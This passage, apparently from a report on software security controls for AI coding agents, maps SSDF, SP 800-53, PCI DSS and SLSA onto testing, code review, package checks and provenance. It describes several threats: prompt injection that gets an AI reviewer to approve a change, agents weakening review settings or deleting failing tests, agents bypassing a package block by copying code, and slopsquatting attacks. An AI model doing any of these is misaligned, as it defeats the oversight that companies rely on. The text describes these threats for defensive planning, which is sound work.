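Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for known patterns, such as a database query built directly from what a user typed. Dynamic testing runs the software and sends it requests or unusual inputs to see how it responds. Unit tests run small parts of the code and compare the results with what the test's author expected.

In Andročec's experiment, static and dynamic tools found largely different problems. A passive dynamic scan, which only observes the application's normal responses, produced just over half of the 6,721 findings, many of them missing headers or weak cookie settings. All 699 serious findings came from static tools, and 542 of those were advisories about packages. Andročec had excluded another 832 findings from these counts as probable false alarms.

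None of these methods reliably detects omissions. The code below simplifies a real flaw that Compagna describes in Home Assistant, a home-automation program. The test is an illustration.

```python
# Make the error log available in the web interface
http.register_static_path("/api/error_log", log_path)

# Unit test
async def test_error_log(logged_in_client):
    response = await logged_in_client.get("/api/error_log")
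    assert response.status == 200
```

The test passes because a logged-in user receives the log. But the server delivers static files without checking who requested them, so anyone on the network can read a log that may contain sensitive data. A static scanner is unlikely to flag this, since serving static files is normal. A dynamic scanner can fetch the log without logging in, but it can report a problem only if it has been told that the log should be private. The missing unit test would make the same request without a login and check that the server refuses it.

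Booth and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which they call "failure path testing", in an example under PW.8.2. If an agent writes the code and its tests, both may omit the login check. Fable 5.1 was the only model on the Endor Labs leaderboard to write a secure version of this feature. It first read the server's code and found that static files bypass the login check.

Some flaws are even harder to see. In one task set by Zhao and colleagues, an agent wrote a password check for Django, a web framework. The function always gave the right answer, but it returned immediately for accounts with no usable password. The secure version does a dummy calculation for those accounts so that the check takes as long as it does for any other. An attacker who measures the delay can learn which usernames exist. A functional test that checks only the answer cannot detect this flaw, and a dynamic test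 would have to compare response times.

Another example under PW.8.2 is to add tests for previously reported vulnerabilities, which are much easier to test for than undiscovered ones. Most of the security tests in SusVibes are of this kind. Such tests are particularly useful with agents, which may rewrite a function and reintroduce a mistake that a person fixed years ago.

### What the organisation has to decide

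The controls set no limit on the number of flaws and no minimum set of tests. PW.5 refers to severity criteria that the organisation defines, and PW.8.1 lets the organisation decide that it doesn't need to test running code. The organisation can also fill in the blanks in SA-11 with demanding values or very weak ones. One company might block every release that has a serious finding, while another runs a few unit tests once a quarter, and both could show an auditor a completed control.

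The controls also do not specify when to repeat the tests after a change of model. The closest requirement, in SA-15, is that the organisation review its development tools and their settings at a frequency it chooses. Booth and colleagues also suggest formal change management when a team updates a compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run. They give no similar example for coding agents, whose output can change far more between versions.

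An annual review would miss most changes to AI coding models and tools, and these changes can affect the security of the generated code. On Endor Labs' tasks, the security score nearly doubled between Fable 5.0 and Fable 5.1, from 19.6% to 37.4%. Not every update brings an improvement. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 scored 14.5% and its predecessor 16.8%, a difference of only four or five tasks. The surrounding tool also matters, since Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Cursor. Customers may not know which version they are using. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* (2026) describes a test in which Cursor served a mix of Fable 5 variants with and without extended reasoning.

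NIST replies that organisations should set these details according to risk. Booth and colleagues say that the SSDF is not meant as a checklist, and that risk, cost, feasibility and applicability should determine how much effort each practice receives. As elsewhere in the frameworks, general wording also keeps the guidance from dating quickly. A threshold based on the best agents of spring 2026, for example, would have been out of date by September. But this approach works only if the organisation actually sets the details. A policy written before it used agents may contain values that suited a small team of trained programmers writing much less code.

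For a payment system, a completed version might require static analysis and unit tests on every change, including tests of what happens when a user lacks permission, and a dynamic scan before each release. It could forbid any release with an unresolved serious finding unless a named manager accepts the risk in writing. It could also require the team to rerun a fixed set of its own coding tasks whenever the model, coding tool or instruction file changes.

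If a model passes 40% of the 30 tasks, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the team would only sometimes notice a change as large as the one between Fable 5.0 and 5.1. With 200 tasks, the margin falls to about seven points. A small company may find it cheaper to run each of its 30 tasks several times. This reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers but doesn't make the tasks more representative of the company's code.

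## Code review and change approval

Automated tests seldom detect a missing safeguard, so organisations also have someone read a change before it goes live. This step includes both code review, to find mistakes, and change approval, in which someone with authority decides whether the change can go ahead. A colleague who reads and approves a pull request does both. Separation of duties prevents programmers from approving their own work. With a coding agent, a machine may do all the reading, and the only person involved may be the one who asked for the change.

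### What the controls require

Under SSDF task PW.7.1, an organisation decides whether to use code review, code analysis or both. Booth and colleagues define code review as when "a person looks directly at the code". Code analysis uses tools to look for problems and may be fully automatic. An organisation can therefore carry out PW.7 without anyone reading its code, provided that it checks the code against its own secure coding standards and records the problems it finds. The examples listed under PW.7 rely more on people, but they are optional. They include peer review, expert checks for backdoors, and having a person go through the results of a static analysis tool.

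PW.7 also doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the author. PW.2.1, the equivalent task for software designs, does call for review by a qualified person who was "not involved with the design", an automated process, or both. For code, independence appears only in the examples. In Example 4 under PS.1.1, which covers access to stored code, the code owner reviews and approves all changes that other people make, but the example doesn't cover the owner's own changes.

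SP 800-53 deals with approval mainly through three controls:

- CM-3 (configuration change control) requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control. It must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with explicit attention to security and privacy, and keep a record. The control does not specify who approves.
- CM-5 (access restrictions for change) requires limits on who can change a system. In its explanation of the control, NIST expects only qualified and authorised individuals to have the access needed to initiate changes.
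- AC-5 (separation of duties) requires an organisation to identify the duties that individuals must not combine, and to set access rights accordingly. The list of duties is a blank for the organisation to fill in.

The enhancement CM-5(4) comes closest to a fixed rule. Two qualified individuals must approve and implement any change to the components the organisation lists, and both are accountable for it. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, shows no baseline for this enhancement, so an organisation has to choose to adopt it. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-5 in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. The August 2025 release of SP 800-53 did not change the text of any of the three controls.

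SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes, among other steps, but doesn't specify who approves them. ISO/IEC 27002 control 8.32 calls for change management procedures. Control 5.3 calls for separating conflicting duties, and its guidance includes designing, implementing and reviewing code among the duties that may need it.

The strictest wording is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which applies to organisations that handle payment card data. Requirement 6.2.3 is that all custom software be reviewed before release, by people, automated tools or both. If people do the review, requirement 6.2.3.1 is that they must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know code review and secure coding, and that management must also approve the change. The Council counts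 anyone with formal responsibility for releases as management, provided they are neither the author nor the reviewer.

A manual review under PCI DSS therefore needs three people. Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual review, so an organisation that adds a human reviewer to its automatic review must meet a stricter rule. An organisation that uses only automatic review must still authorise and track its changes under requirement 6.5, and separate roles so that nobody can deploy a change without review and approval. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the Council opened this version for comment in June 2026, so the wording may change.

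### Who the author is

None of these controls defines the author of a change. In a human team, the author is the person who wrote the code. When an agent writes it, the author could be the agent, the developer who prompted it, or the person who wrote the ticket (a recorded request for work) that the agent acted on. The table applies the controls to four common cases.

| Case | SSDF | SP 800-53 | SOC 2 CC8.1 | ISO/IEC 27002 | PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 |
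|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer prompts an agent and approves the result alone | Satisfies PW.7 if the developer reads the code | Can satisfy CM-3; AC-5 depends on who the author is | Depends on the company's own control | Can satisfy 8.32; 5.3 depends on who the author is | Fails, because no manager approves |
| A developer prompts an agent and a second developer approves | Satisfies PW.7, and Example 4 if the second developer is the code owner | Can satisfy all three controls | Satisfies a control that asks for one independent approval | Can satisfy both | Needs a third person if the first developer is the author |
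| An agent writes the change and a second AI approves it | Satisfies PW.7 as code analysis, but not Example 4 | No clear answer under CM-3 or AC-5; fails CM-5(4) | Depends on the company's own control | Can satisfy 8.32; no clear answer under 5.3 | Does not apply, because no person reviews the code |
| An agent acts on a ticket and one developer approves | Satisfies PW.7 if the developer reads the code | Can satisfy CM-3; AC-5 depends on who wrote the ticket | Depends on the company's own control | Can satisfy 8.32; 5.3 depends on who wrote the ticket | Fails, because no manager approves |

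The wording is least helpful for a developer who works alone with an agent, because how it applies depends on which of them counts as the author. In SP 800-53, the neighbouring control on least privilege, AC-6, covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users". By analogy, the agent would be one of the developer's processes and the developer would be the author, but AC-5 itself refers only to individuals.

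Treating the agent as the author, so that the developer who prompted it can approve the code, would satisfy the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. NIST explains that separation of duties makes it harder for someone to abuse their privileges without an accomplice, and the PCI Security Standards Council gives a similar reason for separating roles. A dishonest developer could ask an agent to write a backdoor, perhaps disguised as a debugging feature, and then approve it without needing an accomplice.

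The developer's review is still useful against other threats, such as an attacker taking over the agent by prompt injection, because the developer independently checks what the agent wrote. A company can allow for both threats by treating the prompting developer as the author for separation of duties and requiring that developer to read the code before anyone else does.

The number of people a payment company needs to change code depends on whether it treats the AI agent or the developer prompting it as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer can review the code and a second person can give management approval. If the developer is the author, the company also needs a separate reviewer and a manager. PCI DSS permits either reading, but treating the agent as the author gives less protection against a dishonest developer.

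Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, suggests that, at a minimum, more than one person should be aware of every change that reaches production. When an agent acts on a ticket, whether the change meets this minimum depends on where the ticket came from. If a product manager wrote it and a developer approves the code, two people know about the change, though the product manager may have written one sentence and never seen the code. If the approving developer also wrote the ticket, or a monitoring tool opened it automatically, the approver is the only person involved.

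Software that enforces the rule may count accounts instead of people. Branch protection settings in code repositories can block a merge until a set number of reviewers have approved it. If an agent opens the pull request from its own account and the developer who prompted it approves, a simple setting counts two accounts and allows the merge. If the agent uses the developer's account, the same setting may block the developer's approval, even though the same person and agent did the same work. Booth and colleagues suggest tracing every change back to an individual account, but that doesn't identify a responsible person when the account belongs to an agent.

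Sathyanarayanan notes that an engineer who can edit the branch settings can reduce the required number of reviewers to zero and merge a change alone. An agent that runs with an engineer's permissions could do the same. Sathyanarayanan recommends limiting who can edit these settings, alerting all administrators to any edit, and having a second administrator approve important ones. An administrator should also check the repository's log for unauthorised merges every month or quarter.

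### How much code people can read

Even a clear rule on authorship doesn't help if reviewers have too little time. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and reads 300 lines an hour, so it can read 12,000 lines a week. If the team and its agents produce 30,000 lines a week, 18,000 go unread.

To read everything in the same 40 hours, the reviewers would have to cover 750 lines an hour. A company that requires human approval for every change without adding reviewers may get faster and less careful approvals. The approval records would look the same, because they don't show how closely anyone read the code.

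The PCI Security Standards Council notes that code review is tiring and works best when reviewers read small amounts at a time. It advises organisations to monitor reviewers' workload and assign them applications they already know. For coding agents, this suggests limiting the size of each pull request. Splitting a 2,000-line change into ten parts makes each part easier to follow but does not reduce the total amount of code the team must read.

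Vendors often cite larger claims about AI and review. Villa, in *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, argues that review by developers cannot keep up with agents. Villa is a vice president at Sonar, which sells automated code analysis, and some of the figures are weaker than the argument needs:

- Patches from language models change 14 times as much code as those from "traditional tools". Villa uses this to support a claim that AI-generated pull requests are larger than developers' pull requests, but the comparison is with other tools.
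- Projects that use agents add three to five times as many lines. This is a correlation, and busy or fast-growing projects may be more likely to adopt agents.
- Review quality falls sharply beyond about 20 files, a finding Villa attributes to Microsoft research. The number of files is only a rough measure of difficulty. Renaming one function across 30 files is easy to review, while a new encryption routine in a single file is not.
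- Some 38% of developers say that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than code from other developers. The majority did not say so.

An organisation can get better numbers from its own repository by comparing the size of changes made by agents and by people, the time reviewers spend on each, and the number of flaws found after approval.

Villa also reports a Sonar survey in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. If that is typical, many developers leave the checking to the reviewer. A third of security chiefs still rely on manual code review before launch, according to *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* (Udinmwen, 2026).

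### Whether an AI can approve a change

Some companies want to close the gap by having an AI review and approve changes. On a forum run by Vanta, which sells software that checks companies' compliance automatically, RK, in *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, describes plans to drop human approvers for certain tiers of changes. RK asks other users:

- how they define "approval" in their written controls, and whether an AI's pass or fail result can be the authorised control activity
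- how to stop Vanta's pull request test from reporting every automated merge as a failure
- whether anyone has passed a SOC 2 audit this way, and what evidence the auditor wanted.

CC8.1 and CM-3 don't require a human approver, so a company could write a control that lets an AI reviewer pass low-risk changes that meet criteria approved by the head of engineering. A person would then have authorised the rule, but not each change. The auditor decides whether this is enough for a SOC 2 report.

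The failing test may be correct. If the company's control still requires a person to approve every change, each automated merge violates it. The company should therefore rewrite the control before changing the test, and notify customers who rely on the old wording.

The case for AI-only review is strongest when the alternative is a rushed human review. An AI reviewer can read all 30,000 lines, apply the same checklist to each change and report within minutes, without getting tired. People can then spend their time on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.

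The main objection to AI review is that the reviewing model may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. Villa argues that language models review code inconsistently and overlook problems in their own output, so AI review should supplement conventional analysis tools, which give the same result every time. Results from Sun and colleagues partly support this argument. The self-checks they tested were much better than no review but missed about 30% of the flaws.

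A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer misses 30% of flaws, both will miss 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% if they miss the same flaws. Two models from different companies may fall in between, since they have probably learned from much of the same public code. A company can measure the overlap by planting known flaws in test changes and recording which ones each reviewer finds. The test should also include secure changes, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every flaw but be useless.

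Villa's preferred remedy also has limits, because conventional scanners tend to miss omissions such as the lack of a login check. Villa also wants PW.7 to become mandatory when AI writes the code. This would not guarantee that a person reads the code, because PW.7 lets organisations choose automatic analysis, but it would increase demand for products like Sonar's.

An AI reviewer is also vulnerable to prompt injection, for example through a code comment containing an instruction to approve the change. Denying the reviewer permission to merge code or edit branch settings limits the damage, but a false approval can still let a bad change through if no person has to confirm the reviewer's decision.

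The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* takes a firmer position than the other frameworks. The Council advises against letting an AI system give management-level approval, because AI cannot accept responsibility. AI may inform an approval decision and carry out the work afterwards. It may write, test and deploy software, but a person should remain involved in the overall process, and one named individual should be responsible for what the AI does. These principles are guidance, while PCI DSS is binding on the organisations it covers. An AI-only review can therefore comply with requirement 6.2.3 and still go against the Council's advice if no person approves the release.

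### Review by risk tier

A middle position is to base how much human review a change gets on the harm it could do. SP 800-53 allows this, because CM-3 lets an organisation decide which types of change it controls and CM-5(4) lets it choose which components need two people to authorise a change. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests that human approval of AI actions could range from blanket approval to separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. Its example is installing software patches, which is more predictable than writing new code.

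A company might use tiers like these:

| Tier | Examples | Review and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wording on help pages, layout of internal reports | Automatic tests and an AI reviewer, under criteria that a named manager has approved; a person reads a sample |
| Medium | Ordinary features that do not handle sensitive data | A developer other than the one who prompted the agent |
| High | Login, payments, permissions, build settings | A second developer with security expertise, then a release manager |

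The high tier should also include anything that affects the review process, such as branch settings, instruction files, the AI reviewer's criteria and the rules that assign changes to tiers. Otherwise an agent could weaken a check through a change classed as low-risk and then exploit the weakened check. Changes to tests need similar care, because an agent can make a failing test pass by deleting the part that fails.

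In the earlier example, the team can read 12,000 of its 30,000 lines a week. If 10,000 lines fall into the medium and high tiers, reading them takes about 33 hours. In the remaining seven hours or so, the team can read 2,000 of the 20,000 lines in the low tier. If the upper tiers contain more than 12,000 lines, the company has to add reviewers or produce less code. It should not move changes into a lower tier just to clear the queue.

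Assigning the tier is the hardest part. The agent that wrote the change should not do it, since a mistaken or compromised agent would probably understate the risk. Fixed rules based only on file location are more reliable, but they can miss a dangerous change in an ordinary place. Such a rule might have put the Home Assistant error-log feature in the low tier. A better rule would also raise the tier of any change that adds a new web address, opens a file to outside users or alters a permission check.

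The sample of low-tier changes shows whether the rules work. If reviewers find a serious flaw in it, the company should correct the rule that let the change through and look for similar changes that have already gone live. Booth and colleagues similarly advise organisations to review automated decisions on security checks periodically.

Organisations can also limit the damage from changes that nobody has read. Under SSDF practice PS.4, they release updates in stages and keep a way to reverse them, so a fault may affect only a few users before someone notices. This works best for visible failures, because a backdoor or a missing permission check can pass through every stage without causing an error. Reversing an update can also bring back a vulnerability that the update fixed. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend blocking unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions, and a company that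 lets an agent reverse releases should apply that restriction to the agent too.

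## Controls on third-party packages

A reviewer who reads every line of a pull request may still see only a fraction of the new code, because a single line can add a package (reusable software published by someone outside the organisation). That package may contain thousands of lines and bring in further packages. Security frameworks have controls for choosing and checking such components. These controls assume that somebody chose the component, which is not always true when a coding agent adds it.

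### How an agent adds a package

Most Python packages come from the public registry PyPI, and most JavaScript packages come from another, npm. An agent that needs to create a PDF, for example, writes code that uses a PDF package and runs an install command with the package's name. The package manager looks up that exact name in the registry and downloads the package, along with any others it depends on. Installation can run code from the package, so a malicious package may steal credentials before anyone reviews the pull request. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

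A language model generates a package name like any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so the name can look right but belong to no package. Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same names. Tutorials often call a package by the name used in code, which can differ from its registry name. Models also apply naming conventions too broadly. Names like `@ember/service` follow a real npm pattern, but the web framework Ember supplies those modules only inside its main package.

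An attacker can ask a model many coding questions, note which suggested packages don't exist, and register malicious packages under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov estimates that a search on the scale of the study would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

### How often models invent names

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The researchers counted 205,474 different invented names. The names useful to an attacker are those that models keep producing. To test for repetition, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one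 ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

Overall, 19.7% of the packages that models named in that study did not exist. Publications still repeat this figure, including *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). But 13 of the 16 models were open-source models from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current commercial model names nonexistent packages.

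Churilov reused the same prompts in April 2026 with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the models' package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. This was about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024, although the two studies collected the names somewhat differently. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several providers. The registries block registration of some of these names, but PyPI reported that its rules left 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration.

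Small models invent package names much more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, including small open ones, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its code private may therefore get more invented names.

Looking up packages before answering reduces the problem. In the same study, giving the models retrieved information cut the rate to 11.5%. Churilov did not test agents that can search for packages, so their rate may be lower than 3.6%. A lookup stops helping once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then appears in the registry.

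A model can also suggest a package that exists but is the wrong one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested locally run models and found that half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One is `tabula`. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) explains that a developer who wants to extract tables from PDFs needs `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats text tables and was last released in 2012. `tabula` appears harmless, but it would pass a check that the package exists, and whoever controls it could publish a harmful version.

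### Evidence of real attacks

Trying to install a package under an invented name usually produces only an error message. In November 2026, Churilov checked 2,282 names that had not existed when the models produced them six months earlier. By then, 25 of them (about 1%) had been registered, and one had contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers also register such names to keep them away from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

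Churchill describes a near miss at Softjourn, a software company. An engineer's coding agent recommended a package whose name the model had invented. An attacker had already registered that name. Softjourn requires a person to check every package an AI recommends. The engineer found that the package's source repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. The account is second-hand and comes from another company's blog.

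*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers demonstrated the method by using invented names to run code through popular AI assistants.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, describes a larger experiment that used names from company documentation. Researchers examined files that companies publish to help AI agents read their websites. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that would contact them when installed. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The experiment shows that agents install packages nobody has vetted, and that they can pick up a bad name even when they consult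 documentation. It does not measure how often models invent names, because some of the names were probably typing errors or abandoned projects.

### What the controls assume

SSDF task PW.4.1 is to acquire and maintain well-secured components from outside developers. Booth and colleagues suggest evaluating each component for its expected use and re-evaluating it if that use changes. Task PW.4.4 is to verify that components comply with the organisation's requirements "throughout their life cycles".

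Booth and colleagues link both tasks to SR-3 and SR-4 in SP 800-53. SR-3 requires a process for finding and correcting weaknesses in the supply chain, and SR-4 requires records of where components came from. Booth and colleagues don't link either task to SR-11, which requires measures to detect counterfeit components and keep them out. SR-11 applies better to lookalike packages than to invented ones, because a counterfeit imitates a genuine product and an invented package has no original.

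In ISO/IEC 27002, control 5.19 covers the risks of using suppliers' products, 5.20 covers security terms in supplier agreements, and 5.21 covers risks in the technology supply chain. A stranger who uploads a free package has no agreement with the people who install it, and open-source licences usually disclaim all liability. Control 5.20 therefore has little effect on these packages, and the organisation has to rely on its own processes under 5.19 and 5.21.

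All these controls suit a purchase, where someone compares products and picks one. Programmers often skipped that step before they had agents, but they had usually found the package somewhere, perhaps in a manual or through a colleague. An agent can produce a name from memory, install the package within seconds and carry on with the task, without anyone selecting or assessing the package. If the company's evidence for PW.4.1 is a list of installed packages, the new one appears there as though someone had selected and assessed it.

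### A malicious package registered yesterday

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add PDF invoices to an online shop. The agent names a package that did not exist when the model was trained. An attacker registered the name yesterday and uploaded code that produces PDFs correctly but also copies any passwords it finds. The table shows how each of the eight examples that Booth and colleagues give under PW.4.4 applies to this package.

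| Example under PW.4.4 | Result for the malicious package |
|---|---|
| 1. Check regularly for publicly known vulnerabilities | Nothing found, because nobody has reported the package |
| 2. Detect known vulnerabilities automatically | Nothing found, for the same reason |
| 3. Use results from commercial vetting services | May raise an alarm, if a service has already analysed the package |
| 4. Ensure that the component is still maintained | Passes, with a release from yesterday |
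| 5. Plan for components that are no longer maintained | Does not apply |
| 6. Confirm integrity through digital signatures or other means | Passes, because the file is exactly what the attacker published |
| 7. Review, analyse or test the code | May find the password theft, if someone examines the package itself |
| 8. Review libraries for changes of ownership | Nothing found, because the attacker has been the only owner |

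Example 8, which is new in the December 2025 draft, addresses a different attack, in which someone takes over an established package. NIST had planned to finalise the draft by the end of March 2026.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a file since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the signer is honest. Checks on the publisher's identity can also fail. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in the system npm uses to verify where releases come from. The affected packages had about 10 million downloads.

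Only Examples 3 and 7 could catch the invoice package, and both are optional. PW.4.4 also refers to requirements "as defined by the organization", so if the company requires components to have no known critical vulnerabilities, a valid signature and an active maintainer, this package meets all three. The company can truthfully record the control as met while the package is stealing its passwords. An SBOM would also list the package accurately.

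Companies also often run these checks too late, in the build system after the agent has opened a pull request. By then the agent has probably installed the package to test its code, on a machine that may hold working credentials. Rejecting the pull request keeps the package out of the product, but the company still has to replace any credentials on that machine.

### Checks before installation

Four checks can close most of this gap if they apply before the agent installs anything.

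A company can run an internal registry of approved packages and set the package manager to use nothing else. If an AI tool invents a package name, the installation then fails, even if an attacker has registered that name publicly. Booth and colleagues already suggest a repository of vetted open-source components in an example under PW.4.1. The registry must contain only approved packages, because one that automatically copies whatever a user requests from PyPI or npm would deliver the malicious package. It also must not fall back on a public registry when it lacks a package.

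Maintaining the registry mainly takes staff time, since someone has to vet packages and keep them up to date. Developers also have to wait for new packages. If the wait is long, they may let the agent write its own version instead, which is a bad choice for encryption or login code. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) notes that a registry is only as good as the methods used to detect malicious packages. It can also contain a genuine package that is wrong for the task.

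With a **waiting period for new releases**, the package manager or internal registry refuses any version published within, say, the last 14 days. This takes little work to set up and gives security companies and other users time to find malware before the company installs it. It also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a quick way to approve exceptions.

An attacker can get around a waiting period by registering a package name and waiting. A waiting period also works only if somebody notices the malware before it ends, and two weeks may be too short for a package that few people install. A company could reduce this weakness by requiring a longer wait for a package's first release than for an update to an established package. No waiting period would block `tabula`, which has been on PyPI since at least 2012.

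**Pinned versions.** A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, ideally with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The package manager then rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. Spracklen and colleagues recommend this. It protects a project if someone later publishes a malicious update to a package it already uses, but not if the package was malicious from the start, because the lock file would pin the malicious version.

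Pinned packages stay at the same version until someone updates them, so old vulnerabilities can remain. Since an agent can usually edit the lock file, a person should review any change to it.

**A named person approves each new dependency.** This rule reportedly saved Softjourn, and it is the only one of the four checks in which someone asks whether the project needs the package at all. The approver should find the package's name in the official project's documentation and look at the package's age, publisher and any code that runs during installation. Asking the agent whether the package is real is a weaker check. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, three of four models recognised package names they had invented more than 75% of the time, which still leaves many errors.

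If agents propose 20 new packages a week and each takes half an hour to check, the approver spends ten hours a week on them. Security instructions to the agent can increase this work, as they did in Andročec's experiment. An automatic filter can help the approver decide which packages to check first. Raj and Sahu's detector, for example, first checks whether a package exists, then scores ten features of its name and registry entry.

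Spracklen and colleagues warn that attackers can write convincing documentation and build a source repository that looks like a real project, which can fool the approver. An approver may also check only the package the agent named and miss its dozens of dependencies, any of which could be malicious.

A company can make these checks part of PW.4.4 by writing them into its own requirements. For the online shop, these might say that:

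- packages come only from the internal registry;
- a named engineer approves each new package and everything it brings with it;
- releases less than 14 days old need a written exception;
- the lock file pins every version with a hash.

The evidence would include the registry's settings, the approval records and a test in which someone asks the agent to install an unapproved package. The test should continue after the first refusal, because an agent that cannot install a package may download the same code from a web address or copy it into the project. The registry and the lock file don't prevent either of these, so the company also has to restrict the agent's network access and have reviewers look for copied code.

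## Provenance records for AI-generated code

Provenance records are meant to show where a company's own code came from, while a lock file shows only which outside packages went into a product. The records trace a finished program back to one version of its source code, and usually no further. Many of the open questions about AI-generated code concern what happened earlier, while the model was writing it.

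### What the frameworks ask organisations to record

SSDF practices PS.1 to PS.3 cover code from storage to release. PS.1.1 deals with access to stored code, and Booth and colleagues suggest signing commits and tracing each change to an account. PS.2.1 is to let customers check a release, for example by posting its hash on a well-secured website. PS.3.1 is to archive each release with its integrity and provenance data. PS.3.2 is to collect, protect and share provenance data for all components of each release, for example in an SBOM. The examples for PS.3.2 also include updating that data whenever a component changes.

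Response teams are among the intended users of this data. When someone announces a flaw in a library, a team with SBOMs can search them for the affected releases instead of unpacking every product.

Booth and colleagues link both PS.3 tasks to SR-4 in SP 800-53. SR-4 requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and data that it specifies. A company that specified only "hardware and third-party libraries" has no duty under SR-4 to record anything about the code its agents write. PS.3.2 has a similar limit, because most teams take "components" to mean packages.

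Neither framework sets a format for the record, but SLSA recommends one for builds. Lee and colleagues describe SLSA as detailed and actionable but narrow. They assessed version 1.0, and SLSA has since become broader.

### The SLSA levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from source code to user. The current version, 1.2, has two tracks. The build track covers the step that turns source code into a file people can install. The source track, new in this version, covers how the source code changes. An organisation can be at different levels on the two tracks.

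| Level | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A provenance record exists | Helps to catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | Builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing key | Resists tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | The code is under version control | Each version has a fixed identity |
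| Source L2 | The platform keeps the full history and issues a record for each new version | Shows who changed what, and when |
| Source L3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, such as passing tests | Shows that the rules applied to each version |
| Source L4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change | No one person can change protected code alone |

SLSA's *Source*, which sets out the second track, defines a trusted person as a human. To meet level 4, two people must therefore review a change that a coding agent uploads from its own account, but one reviewer besides the developer is enough if a developer uploads the same change. As with code-owner approval, the number of people who check the code depends on whose account the agent uses.

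Level 4 also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. The examples are Dependabot, which updates packages, and bots that copy code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or codebase. A coding agent fits this description poorly, since a stranger can steer it by prompt injection. But prompt injection doesn't change the agent's codebase, so a company could still argue that its agent qualifies.

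The SLSA specification defines "source" as whatever people "directly authored or reviewed" and traces provenance no further back. Code that a model wrote and a person reviewed therefore counts as source, and the build record does not cover its earlier history. If no person wrote or reviewed the code, it does not meet the definition, though a build platform would process it the same way.

### One record, field by field

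Suppose the online shop releases version 2.4 of its software. The table shows a simplified build record in SLSA's recommended format, with invented values.

| Field | Example value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | `shop-2.4.zip`, with its SHA-256 hash | Which exact file does this record describe? |
| `builder.id` | The hosted build service | Which platform ran the build and vouches for the record? |
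| `buildType` | Standard release workflow | What kind of build was it, and how should a reader interpret the parameters? |
| `externalParameters` | Repository `shop`, tag `v2.4` | What did the person or system that started the build ask for? |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Commit `7fd1a60b…` | Which version of the source code went in? |
| `metadata` | Build number, start and end times | When did the build run, and which logs belong to it? |

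The commit identifier fixes the version because it depends on the content, whereas someone may be able to move a tag to different code later. `resolvedDependencies` can also list the packages that the build downloaded. This field does not replace an SBOM, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at Build L3, and the field need not include a package's version or licence.

A provenance record has no effect unless somebody inspects it, as SLSA's *Build* points out. A customer who downloads the shop's software would check it as follows:

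1. Verify the signature on the record with keys the customer already trusts.
2. Calculate the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the one in `subject`.
3. Look up the builder in the customer's own list of trusted builders, which gives the highest level the customer accepts from each.
4. Compare the repository, build type and parameters with the expected values, and reject the file if any parameter is unfamiliar.

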